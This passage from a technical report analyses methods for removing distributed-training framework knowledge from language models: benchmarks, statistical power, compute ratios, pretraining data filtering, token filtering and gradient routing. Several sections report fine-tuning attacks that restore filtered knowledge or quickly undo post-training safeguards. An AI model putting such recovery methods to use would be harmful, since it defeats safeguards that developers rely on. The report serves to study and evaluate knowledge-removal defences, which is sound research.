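The scoring program compiles the code, runs it and compares the result with that of a handwritten serial version. Code fails if it takes more than three minutes or doesn't use the required programming model, so a serial loop doesn't pass as OpenMP. The main score, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. More generally, if c of N attempts at a task are correct, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

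pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 5 correct attempts out of 20, pass@1 is 25 per cent and pass@5 is 81 per cent.

ParEval also measures how much faster the code runs than the serial version, and divides this speedup by the number of processors to calculate efficiency. A removal experiment should report both figures too. Nichols and colleagues found that the models that wrote correct code most often did not always write the fastest code, so removal could make a model's code slower without making it less correct.

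In 2024, GPT-3.5 scored 39.6 per cent on ParEval's parallel tasks and GPT-4 scored 37.8, while both scored about 76 on the serial ones. Most open models scored between 10 and 19 on the parallel tasks, and MPI was the hardest programming model. These scores are out of date, but nobody seems to have published a full set for a current leading model, though recent papers report partial results. *ParaCodex* (2026) reports that its coding agent produced valid code for all four ParEval programs it translated from CUDA to OpenMP, and *ParEVO* (2026) uses ParEval to test models fine-tuned on parallel code.

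Leading models may well solve most of ParEval's 420 tasks by now. If so, moderate damage to such a model would hardly show in its score. Researchers who train models from scratch for a removal experiment will probably use much smaller ones, whose scores should still have room to fall.

Stronger models need harder tests, and several newer ones are available. *ParEval-Repo* (2025) covers the translation of whole repositories, *CodegenBench* (2026) covers parallel code on different processor architectures, and *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) tests agents that optimise code. *From Large to Small* (2025) provides 3,126 pairs of C++ and CUDA programs, compared with ParEval's 60 CUDA tasks, but the pairs come from public code files, so a model may have seen the originals in training. On CommBench, the best of seven models, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 57.4 per cent of the tasks. For 30.7 per cent of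 the tasks, its code was both correct and at least 95 per cent as fast as the reference.

### Why a general coding test would miss the damage

HumanEval, a widely used coding test, consists of 164 short Python functions. A model could forget MPI completely and still write all of them.

HumanEval scores are a poor guide to parallel-programming skill, even in models that have had no knowledge removed. Nichols and colleagues cite HumanEval scores of 84.1 per cent for GPT-4 and 61.5 per cent for GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5 did slightly better on ParEval's parallel tasks.

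An average over many parallel tasks can hide narrow gaps too. In Ma and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved all four NCCL tasks at the first attempt but none of the 41 tasks for three specialised libraries. This is mildly encouraging for removal because it shows that a model can handle NCCL without knowing related, more specialised libraries. But four tasks are very few, and never having learned a library is different from having that knowledge removed. An experiment needs a separate score for the skills closest to the forget set.

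### Testing the adjacent skills

The adjacent-skill set could have 60 tasks in each of four areas. The table gives a sample from each.

| Skill | Sample task | What the scorer checks besides the result |
|---|---|---|
| MPI collectives | Build a ring all-reduce for seven processes from sends and receives | Each process sends about 1.7 times the size of its list |
| NCCL | Repair a program that hangs because one GPU skips a collective | The program also works on two, four and eight GPUs |
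| Distributed linear algebra | Multiply two matrices stored in blocks on four GPUs | No GPU ever holds a whole matrix |
| Adjoint checkpointing | Differentiate a 100-step simulation with room for 20 states | Memory stays within the limit |

CommBench could supply some of these tasks. Of its 101 tasks, 39 use CUDA's basic functions, NCCL, NVSHMEM (NVIDIA's library for direct access to another GPU's memory) or libibverbs (a library for programming fast network cards). Many of the others come from systems that serve language models, and a simulation programmer wouldn't need them.

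Where possible, each task should be paired with a similar one about neural networks. The matrix multiplication is paired with a tensor-parallel layer, which belongs to the disputed band. If a treated model fails the layer but passes the multiplication, the removal has probably left the numerical method intact. If it fails both, the removal has damaged a skill that scientists need.

Checks on memory and communication matter as much for the adjacent-skill set as for the forget set. Deng and colleagues received 216 solutions from six models. Of these, 102 passed the developers' original tests, but only 69 also passed additional hidden tests. To write the hidden tests, an agent produced wrong solutions that passed the original tests, then looked for tests that those solutions would fail. One wrong solution sent 65,536 numbers between two parts of a program when only 655 had changed. The same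 procedure would work for the adjacent-skill set.

Poor instructions can also make a model seem to lack knowledge it has. When Deng and colleagues gave two models the developers' own descriptions of the Megatron-LM changes, neither solved any of the tasks, largely because the descriptions left out names that the tests relied on. Instructions for the retain set should give every name invented for a task. Instructions for the forget set should leave out the framework's own names, since the model is supposed to have forgotten them.

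### How large a difference has to be

A score on 420 tasks has some random error. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error (the typical size of that error) is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.4 points for a score of 50 per cent on 420 tasks. The standard error of the difference between two such independent scores is √2 times as large, or 3.45 points. The scores must differ by 1.96 times that, or 6.8 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

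If treatment really lowered the score by 6.8 points, the experiment would detect the drop only about half the time. The drop would have to be about 9.7 points for an 80 per cent chance of detection. On the 60 MPI tasks alone, two scores must differ by 18 points to be distinguishable.

The simplest improvement is to pair the results, comparing the two models task by task. Tasks that both solve or both fail then add no error. The standard error of a small difference is roughly √(q/n), where q is the share of tasks that exactly one model solves. If each model independently solved half the tasks at random, they would disagree on about half, and the standard error would again be 3.45 points. A treated model should agree with its original far more often. If they disagree on 10 per cent of the tasks, the standard error is 1.5 points and a difference of about 3 points is enough.

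Repeated attempts reduce the error from luck. Suppose each model solves half the tasks on average, so the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is 0.25. Suppose also that 0.15 of this variance comes from differences in task difficulty and 0.10 from luck, and that the treatment effect varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The designs then compare as follows.

| Design | Standard error of the difference | Smallest distinguishable difference |
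|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt per task | 3.5 points | 6.8 points |
| Unpaired, 20 attempts per task | 2.7 points | 5.3 points |
| Paired, one attempt per task | 2.2 points | 4.4 points |
| Paired, 20 attempts per task | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |

Nichols and colleagues also used 20 attempts for pass@1. Repetition adds little when the attempts produce the same output, and they noticed that GPT-4 often gave the same output in most or all of its 20 attempts.

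ParEval's 420 tasks are 60 problems in seven versions each, so they are not fully independent. If results on versions of the same problem have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.2 times as large as it would be for independent tasks, and the unpaired threshold rises from 6.8 points to 10. It is safer to average each model's results over the seven versions and then compare the models on the 60 problems.

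Results from tests with agents vary more. Fan and colleagues tuned the same job three times with the same agent and gained 54.7, 22.4 and 24.7 per cent, so a single attempt at the training job is very weak evidence. Deng and colleagues ran each model once on each of their 36 tasks. GPT-6 Sol led GPT-5.6 Sol by 14 tasks to 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

More tasks and attempts don't reduce the variation between removal runs. Removing the same knowledge twice with different random seeds may do different amounts of damage, so researchers should repeat the removal as well as the test. They should also report a range for the damage. A measured drop of 1 point with a standard error of 0.7 means the true drop is probably below 2.4 points, which is more useful than saying the experiment found no significant drop.

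### The compute ratio

Task scores are of little use once a model fails every task. Loss on ordinary text is a finer measure. It shows how well the model predicts each next token, and is the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. *HPC-Coder* (Nichols, Marathe and colleagues, 2023) notes that perplexity measures a model's confidence, not its accuracy, although lower values usually go with better results on tasks.

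A difference in loss means little on its own, so it helps to convert it into training compute. The compute ratio is the share of its training run that an untreated model needed to reach the treated model's loss on a given kind of text:

compute ratio = compute the untreated model had used when it reached that loss / compute of its whole run.

Suppose the untreated model used 10²² arithmetic operations in training, and after 10²⁰ it predicted framework manuals as well as the treated model does now. The compute ratio is 10²⁰/10²², or 0.01. The slowdown is 1 divided by this ratio, or 100 times. The ratio should be low on framework text and stay close to 1 on MPI code.

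Small changes in loss can mean large changes in the compute ratio. Suppose that loss on some kind of text is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. If a treated model's loss is 26 per cent higher than the untreated model's, its compute ratio is 0.01. If its loss is only 1 per cent higher, the ratio is 0.82, as if the model had missed the last 18 per cent of its training. A seemingly negligible increase in the model's loss on the retain set can therefore represent real damage to the skills it was meant to keep.

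The measurement needs text that was not used in the removal. For framework knowledge, this could be manuals, configuration files and bug reports. For parallel programming, *HPC-Coder* shows one way to gather it. The paper collected C and C++ files from GitHub repositories with topics related to high-performance computing, then dropped duplicates and very large or very small files, which reduced the set from 239,469 files to 196,140. Any framework code would still have to be filtered out.

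Most words in a DeepSpeed manual are ordinary English, which a treated model can still predict. Averaging the loss over the whole manual therefore makes the removal look weaker than it is, so researchers should also compute the loss on names and settings alone. Using snapshots from the middle of a training run also makes the slowdown look too small. Models usually improve as the learning rate falls towards the end of a run, so a snapshot does worse than a complete but shorter run would. Separate shorter runs avoid this problem but take more compute.

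The slowdown ratio measures only how well an unlearned model predicts framework text. The model may predict that text badly while its weights still hold the knowledge, and its loss can even be higher than the earliest snapshot's. A slowdown of 100 times therefore doesn't mean that relearning would take a hundredth of the original training.

### Control models

At least three other models should take the same tests as the treated one.

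The first comparison model is an untreated one with the same design, data and training. Its scores show how much knowledge and skill the treatment could have removed. Ideally there would be two untreated models, trained with different random seeds, because the difference between their scores shows how much scores vary without treatment.

The second is a filtered reference model, trained from scratch without the forget set. Its score on framework questions shows how well a model can do by guessing and general reasoning. If it answers 15 per cent of them correctly, an unlearned model that also scores 15 per cent is behaving like a model that never learned the material. A score of zero would be suspicious, because it could mean that the model has learned to avoid the subject. When the treatment is document filtering, the treated model and the filtered reference model may be the same.

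The third is a model trained with an equal amount of random text removed from its data. Filtering shrinks the training set, which alone could lower scores. If the filtered model loses 4 points on the adjacent skills and this control loses 1, about 3 points come from removing the specific text the filter targeted. The random text should match the forget set's mix of code, manuals and discussion, since removing code probably harms programming more than removing news articles does. For unlearning, the equivalent control applies the same method, for the same number of training steps, to a random set of similar text.

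Training several models from scratch is expensive, so such an experiment would probably start with small ones. They must still be good enough at parallel programming for a loss of skill to show in their scores. A model that solves 5 per cent of ParEval can drop by only 5 percentage points, however much damage the treatment does.

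## Filtering the pretraining data

A filter that works keeps framework knowledge out of the weights altogether, so nobody can recover it later. However, developers have to train the model from scratch. The filter also misses some framework text and removes some text about ordinary parallel programming.

Three studies have tried this on other subjects, namely biology relevant to weapons, hazardous weapons in general, and medicine.

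### How a filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe their pipeline in the most detail in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted models without knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. As a fairly harmless stand-in for that knowledge, they used the subject matter of WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on topics such as dual-use virology and the genetic engineering of viruses.

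They first built a keyword list by giving 15,231 papers on these topics to Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, which extracted technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. In a second pass, the model kept only the terms relevant to biological risk. They also dropped any term for which fewer than 40 per cent of the occurrences were in these papers rather than in general biology papers. This left 6,178 terms. A simple program then searched all 410 million documents of the main training set for these terms, which takes little compute and needs no GPU. About 92 per cent of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data.

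O'Brien and colleagues then ran a classifier on the remaining 8 per cent. They built it by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on nearly 200,000 documents to tell target text from harmless text. Most of their original examples were scientific papers, so they had another model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles. Otherwise, the classifier might have missed the same facts in a different form. A framework filter has the same problem, because a fact about FSDP can appear in a manual, a bug report, a commented script or a blog post.

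The classifier gives each document a score between 0 and 1, and the developers drop documents that score above a threshold they choose. O'Brien and colleagues split long documents into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. In the text for the final phase of training, a threshold of 0.5 removed 2 per cent of the documents and a threshold of 0.0105 removed 5 per cent. Dropping every document that matched the keyword list, without using the classifier, removed 9 per cent.

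The last step is to train one model on the remaining data and an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data for comparison. Filtering shrinks the data, so O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of the remaining text to train their filtered models on as many tokens as the unfiltered one. The version of their filter that needed the most computation used only 0.83 per cent as much as training one model. Training each model took about five days on 128 H100 GPUs.

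For framework knowledge, the classifier's target examples could come from the frameworks' repositories, manuals and bug trackers. Its harmless examples should be mostly material on adjacent skills, such as NCCL programs and adjoint codes, because a classifier that learns to separate DeepSpeed manuals from cookery pages and news will probably learn to recognise parallel computing in general.

### What document filtering has achieved

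O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text in the main phase, then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and exercises in the final phase. Their strong filter used only the keyword list and removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase and 9.4 per cent in the final phase. Their weak filter was the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it also used the classifier and removed 5 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent on every test in the table.

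| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP-Bio, without the guessable questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

The guessable questions are the 405 that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. Choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the full test. The version without options compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each answer on its own, and there the filtered models scored close to chance. The multiple-choice scores therefore probably understate how much knowledge the filtering removed, which is another reason to have models write their answers in a test of framework knowledge.

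Filtering seems to reduce general knowledge only slightly. Scores on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter and 0.1 with the weak one. Some of the 1.7-point drop may be intended, because MMLU includes questions on virology and biology. Differences between single training runs are also hard to interpret. On LAMBADA, a test in which models guess the last word of a passage, the model trained with the weak filter scored 7 points higher than the same model trained on unfiltered data, and it's difficult to see why removing virology papers would help with that.

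O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the biothreat papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with post-training safeguards, which are methods that change an already trained model. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the post-training safeguards but didn't bring back any of the knowledge missing from the filtered models. The filtered models could still use the information when it was in the prompt.

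Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic got a weaker result when they filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). Filtering lowered the score of what they call a medium-sized model on weapons questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter removed half of the advantage on questions that were hard to guess. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, mathematics, code or prose at this setting. Filtering too aggressively mainly reduced the model's performance in chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the target.

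Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they tested six kinds of classifier on documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet following written rules did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. (F1 combines the share of target text that a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they scanned everything with the small model and tried Sonnet as a second check. With this check the filter stopped working, and the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. Developers of a framework filter can easily avoid this problem by testing classifiers on real framework documents, which are public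 and plentiful.

There is some reason to expect these results to carry over to framework knowledge. Other researchers have filtered toxic text and sometimes made their models easier to misuse, which seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but fails for general ways of behaving. Framework interfaces and measured results on layouts fit the first description very well, but design ideas don't, because a model can partly rebuild them.

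The resistance to fine-tuning is less likely to carry over. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not a large amount, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps can run thousands. Their attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They expect the main obstacle to be a shortage of good text, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Framework manuals and source code are free to download, so this obstacle hardly exists for distributed training.

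### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Both of those studies dropped whole documents. This suits biology papers, most of which are clearly either about dangerous viruses or not, but code is more mixed. A Python script may start its processes with MPI, divide up its input files, import DeepSpeed, train a network, and gather the results with MPI again. Suppose 60 of its 400 tokens belong to DeepSpeed. Document filtering either loses 340 tokens of useful parallel code or keeps 60 tokens of framework code.

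Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested two ways of removing only the offending tokens. In loss masking, the model reads the whole document, but training ignores how well it predicts the tokens to be forgotten. If R is the set of positions to keep, the model learns from

loss = −Σ log P(token t | all earlier tokens), summed over the positions t in R.

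Token removal uses the same sum but also replaces every token to be forgotten with a placeholder in the model's input. In the example, loss masking would keep the line that imports DeepSpeed in the input but would not train the model to predict it. Token removal would also replace that line with placeholders.

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the forget set and biology as the adjacent skill. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. In one comparison, they filtered the training data of 521-million-parameter models at many thresholds, removing 3 to 50 per cent of all tokens. At every level of damage to medical knowledge, token filtering harmed biology knowledge less than document filtering did.

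At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown on medical text was more than 7,000-fold for token removal (a compute ratio of about 0.00014) and around 30-fold for document filtering (about 0.03). Both filters became more effective as the models grew. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical entrance and licensing exams. Token filtering lowered the biology score slightly and had no visible effect on more distant subjects.

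The knowledge is easier to restore than the figure of 7,000 suggests. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched the untreated one. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method. The loss-masked model needed 3 times as many as the RMU model, and the model with token removal needed 13 times as many. Token removal had more than 200 times the slowdown of document filtering but took only about nine times as many tokens to undo.

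To label tokens for filtering, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal state into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that weakly activated one, so that a phrase like "insert the catheter" was labelled as a whole. They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the full training set. Its F1 score was 0.89, lower than their document classifier's 0.94, but filtering tokens still gave better results than filtering documents.

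Public autoencoders may well have no feature for DeepSpeed configuration, but Rathi and Radford got almost as good a filter without such features by labelling whole sentences or documents and training the token classifier on those labels. For code, a parser would be more exact. It can find the line that imports DeepSpeed, follow the objects that DeepSpeed creates, and mark every later call that uses them, including calls like `engine.step()` that contain no framework name. This doesn't work for prose, so manuals and forum posts would still need a classifier.

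Both versions of token filtering have drawbacks for code. Token removal can hide a variable's definition but leave its uses, so the model may learn to write programs with undefined variables. Loss masking keeps the program readable, but the model can still learn from the framework code it reads. For example, if a script sets a ZeRO stage and the next comment says that each GPU now stores a sixty-fourth of the parameters, the model has to predict the comment from the setting. It could learn what the setting does without being trained to write it. Rathi and Radford raise the same concern about loss masking, and their fine-tuning results are consistent with it. They ran no programming benchmark, so the size of the undefined-variable problem is unknown.

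Rathi and Radford also looked at how filtered models answer questions about the missing subject. Some answers were repetitive, and others were fluent but false. A model without framework knowledge would probably invent plausible keys when asked for a DeepSpeed configuration, which would waste the user's time. Developers could train it to decline instead. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions, the model with token removal refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one and didn't refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

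### What is different about framework text

Open-source code gets copied, which is the biggest difference from biology papers. A developer may fork Megatron-LM (make their own copy of the repository and change it) or vendor it (put a copy of its source files inside another project). Removing the official repository leaves these copies in the data, sometimes under new names. Model developers can search for files that closely match the originals, as they already do to remove duplicates, but this search will miss a heavily edited fork.

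Copies also make a filter's recall misleading. Recall is the share of the target text that the filter removes. Suppose a filter has 95 per cent recall and misses documents independently. A setting that appears in 10 documents then has a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of disappearing completely. For a setting that appears in 50 documents the chance is 8 per cent, and for one that appears in 200 it's about 1 in 30,000. The filter would therefore remove obscure facts, such as a bug in one version of DeepSpeed, much more reliably than the common settings that most people need. In practice the misses are not independent, since a filter that misses one copy of a file will probably miss identical copies. That makes it even more important to remove duplicates before filtering. Developers should also measure recall on individual facts, by checking how many documents in the filtered data still contain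 each name in the forget set.

Academic papers pose a different problem because they often mention how the researchers trained their models. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, is about biology and safety, but an appendix lists the settings for training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 128 H100 GPUs, including the ZeRO stage, the number of sequences per GPU and the use of activation recomputation. It also reports that the GPUs ran at 56 per cent of their peak speed. The forget set covers exactly this kind of layout know-how. A classifier that averages over a document would let the paper through, and one that reacts to any suspicious chunk would drop 60 pages because of one or two tables. Surveys such as Amer and colleagues' are harder still, since they explain collective operations a few pages before they compare layouts. Token filtering could handle both cases.

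Forum answers are short and informal, and they often stray from the question. Someone may ask why an FSDP job hangs and get an answer about NCCL network settings that would help a fluid-dynamics programmer just as much. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filter did poorly on forum text. Most of the StackExchange documents it removed seemed to be false positives, including a question about protecting .NET programs from reverse engineering.

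The vocabulary also overlaps, since "shard", "all-reduce", "rank", "pipeline" and "scatter" all occur in ordinary parallel programming. Under the rules from *Deep Ignorance*, "all-reduce" could easily pass the 40 per cent test because it is so common in text about neural networks. An MPI tutorial that mentions all-reduce and all-gather would then contain two listed terms, and the strong filter would wrongly drop it. A framework list should contain only terms that hardly ever occur elsewhere, such as `SHARD_GRAD_OP`, and use a much stricter test than 40 per cent. A classifier that takes context into account would handle the shared words better.

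A loose keyword list can flag a lot of harmless text. The list in *Deep Ignorance* found 98 per cent of the target documents in a labelled test set, but only 58 per cent of the documents it flagged were targets. These figures and the reported accuracy imply that it also flagged about 54 per cent of the harmless documents, most of which were about general biology. O'Brien and colleagues could accept this because they mainly wanted to protect unrelated abilities. A framework filter that dropped half of all MPI and NCCL text would remove much of the material that teaches the parallel-programming skill it is meant to preserve.

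### Moving the threshold

These invented figures illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the training data contains 500 million tokens of framework text and 2 billion tokens of other text about parallel computing. A document filter removes 95 per cent of the framework text, leaving 25 million tokens, but it also wrongly removes 20 per cent of the other text, or 400 million tokens.

Lowering the threshold removes more of both kinds of text. The other rows are estimates that assume the classifier's underlying scores for the two kinds follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, the 95 and 20 per cent figures put the curves about 2.5 standard deviations apart, and the other rows are calculated from that distance.

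| Framework text found | Framework text left | Parallel-computing text wrongly removed | Parallel-computing text lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100M tokens | 5% | 100M tokens |
| 90% | 50M tokens | 11% | 230M tokens |
| 95% | 25M tokens | 20% | 400M tokens |
| 99% | 5M tokens | 44% | 870M tokens |
| 99.9% | 0.5M tokens | 73% | 1,450M tokens |

The stricter the filter, the more useful text it loses for each token of framework text it removes. Raising the share of framework text removed from 80 to 90 per cent takes out 50 million more tokens of it and loses 130 million tokens of useful text, or 2.6 useful tokens for each one removed. Going from 95 to 99 per cent takes out only 20 million more and loses 470 million useful tokens, or about 24 for each one removed.

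It isn't clear what a model would learn from the leftover 25 million tokens. If they were a fair sample of the original text, the filtered model would see as much framework text in its whole training as an unfiltered model sees in the first 5 per cent. This suggests that filtering would slow the learning of this material by a factor of at most about 20. However, a classifier mostly misses borderline text, such as a passing mention of DeepSpeed in a news article, from which a model learns less than it would from the DeepSpeed manual. On the other hand, 25 million tokens could include several complete copies of Megatron-LM under other names.

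The losses would also be uneven. Suppose that 200 million of the 2 billion tokens concern the adjacent skills, and that the filter removes 60 per cent of these. They then account for 120 million of the 400 million lost tokens, and the rest of the parallel-computing text loses only about 16 per cent. ParEval scores might barely change, while a test of NCCL programming could show serious damage.

The right threshold depends partly on the size of the model. Rathi and Radford found that aggressive filters gave larger models a better combination of poor medical prediction and good general prediction, because large models can learn the retained subjects from less text. But aggressive filtering also made prediction worse on all subjects. They warn that much larger models than theirs might learn the forbidden subject from the few examples the filter misses, which experiments on models of 1.8 billion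 parameters can't rule out.

A better classifier helps more than any choice of threshold. Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their labels and found that even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, while each further increase did less additional damage. In the example above, a filter that still found 95 per cent of the framework text but wrongly removed only 5 per cent of the rest would lose 100 million tokens instead of 400 million. Developers could achieve some of this improvement by treating each source separately, with a parser for code, a classifier for papers and a higher threshold for forum posts. They could also accept imperfect labels and change the training method so that labelling errors matter less.

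### Repairing the lost skill

Developers can also try to replace what the filter wrongly removes. O'Brien and colleagues did a simple version of this in the final phase of training, when they filled the gaps left by their weak filter with documents that contained suspicious keywords but that the classifier had approved. This kept the share of scientific text roughly constant. With a framework filter, developers could likewise fill the gaps with MPI, NCCL and CUDA code that the classifier has approved.

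Another option is to train the finished model on extra parallel code. Chaturvedi, Nichols and colleagues (2024) tested this in *HPC-Coder-V2*, although on models that had not lost any parallel-programming skill. They had four language models write programming problems and solutions inspired by 125,000 snippets of open-source code, which produced about 122,000 usable exercises in parallel programming. They then fine-tuned three versions of DeepSeek-Coder, an open code model, on these exercises and two general sets of coding exercises.

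| Model | Parameters | ParEval, parallel tasks | ParEval, serial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPC-Coder-V2 | 1.3 billion | 23.5% | 54.7% |
| HPC-Coder-V2 | 6.7 billion | 33.3% | 67.2% |
| HPC-Coder-V2 | 16 billion | 34.1% | 72.8% |
| Magicoder | 6.7 billion | 30.4% | 73.6% |
| StarCoder2 | 3 billion | 9.6% | 42.7% |

Magicoder is the most informative comparison because its developers also fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model, using one of the same general exercise sets but no special parallel data. The parallel exercises seem to have added about 3 points on parallel tasks, though a gain that small on ParEval could be chance. The HPC-Coder-V2 model scored 6 points lower than Magicoder on serial tasks. Fine-tuning on parallel exercises could make up for a small loss of parallel skill at best.

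Chaturvedi and colleagues also varied the number of MPI exercises from none to 12,000 and left everything else unchanged. The 1.3-billion-parameter model wrote better MPI code as the number rose to 6,000, then stopped improving and got worse at 12,000. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did equally well with any number, including none. The researchers conclude that the larger model had already learned all it could from this data.

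Despite this result, the exercises might still help repair a model trained on filtered data. The larger model had presumably learned MPI from ordinary code during pretraining, so the exercises had little to add. A model trained on data from which the filter had removed much of that code would have more to gain. Removing a moderate amount of MPI text might also do little harm, since a model of that size seems to have more examples than it needs. Both conclusions need to be tested by filtering the pretraining data and then adding the exercises.

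The quality of the exercises mattered more than their number. Models trained on exercises written by Llama 3 70B scored up to 6 points higher on parallel tasks than those trained on exercises written by DBRX, another open model. *ParEVO* is a more recent source to consult on building such data.

Repair data can reintroduce framework knowledge. A fifth of the original snippets in *HPC-Coder-V2* were in Python, which most people use to work with the frameworks, and the models that wrote the exercises had been trained on framework text. Chaturvedi and colleagues identified MPI exercises by strings such as "mpi.h", which would also match a training framework that uses MPI. Developers therefore need to run the new exercises through the same filter as the pretraining data.

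They also need to give the exercises to the unfiltered twin. Otherwise the filtered model's extra practice could hide damage from the filter. Short exercises can also distort the comparison by resembling the benchmark. One published example is to write a loop that adds up numbers in parallel with OpenMP, which is close to what ParEval tests and very far from debugging NCCL or placing checkpoints in an adjoint code. A model could recover its ParEval score through such practice and still be worse at the adjacent skills.

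The scores also help with choosing a model for a first experiment. The 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2 solves too few of the parallel tasks to be useful, but the 1.3-billion-parameter HPC-Coder-V2 solves more than twice as many. A code model of about that size, trained from scratch on filtered data and then fine-tuned on filtered parallel exercises, would probably be good enough and small enough to train several times.

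## Confining the knowledge to removable parameters during training

A document filter must either keep or remove each document, and a wrong decision either leaves framework knowledge in the training data or removes text that teaches parallel programming. Gradient routing is a training method that tolerates more of these mistakes. Developers leave the framework text in the training data but reserve a small part of the network to learn from it. After training, they delete this part, which should remove most of the framework knowledge. They can also keep a copy of the full network, so one training run can produce a restricted model for scientists and an unrestricted one for the developers' own engineers.

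### What happens in a training step

In an ordinary training step, the model predicts the tokens of a text (the forward pass), the training program computes how each parameter contributed to the errors (the backward pass), and the optimizer adjusts all the parameters. Selective Gradient Masking, the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), varies this procedure according to the text's label. It reserves a few attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and a few neurons in every layer.

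Suppose the text is a page of the DeepSpeed manual, labelled as framework text. The whole network predicts the page, and the training program computes gradients for every parameter. It then sets the gradients of the ordinary, unreserved parameters to zero. Leaving aside the details of the optimizer, the update is

reserved parameters: new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

ordinary parameters: new value = old value.

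The model can use everything it knows about English and Python to predict the page, but only the reserved part learns from it.

When the text is an MPI tutorial labelled as text to keep, the training program switches off the reserved part before the forward pass. Only the ordinary parameters are then used to predict the tutorial and updated on it. This prepares them to work after the reserved part is deleted.

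Finally, suppose the text is a blog post on why sharding the optimizer state saves memory, and the classifier can't place it with confidence. The developers leave it unlabelled, and the model trains on it in the normal way, with every parameter active and learning. By this time the reserved part has specialised in framework text, so it should contribute much of the prediction and receive much of the correction. Researchers call this absorption, and it is the main reason to prefer gradient routing to a filter, because the whole network learns from any post the filter misses.

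### Selective Gradient Masking on Spanish and biology

Shilov and colleagues first tested absorption on a 64-million-parameter model they trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish, then deliberately left some of the Spanish text unlabelled.

With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained normally on those 144 million tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage was therefore 965,000/144,000,000, or 0.7 per cent, whereas a filter that missed the same text would leak 100 per cent by definition. Leakage stayed at or below 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, and fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. When all the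 Spanish was labelled, however, filtering removed it just as well and generally left the model better at English.

The explanation for the low leakage is incomplete. Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly unlabelled text updated each group of parameters. The reserved parameters received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English, as expected under absorption. But the ordinary parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, which seems hard to reconcile with such low leakage. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

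Their second test is closer to the problem of framework knowledge because it includes adjacent subjects. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed biology, using labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier. They compared this with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives their results as compute ratios, which they estimated from four untreated models with 34 to 254 million parameters.

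| Method | Biology | Adjacent subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Weak filter | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Strict filter | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.15 |

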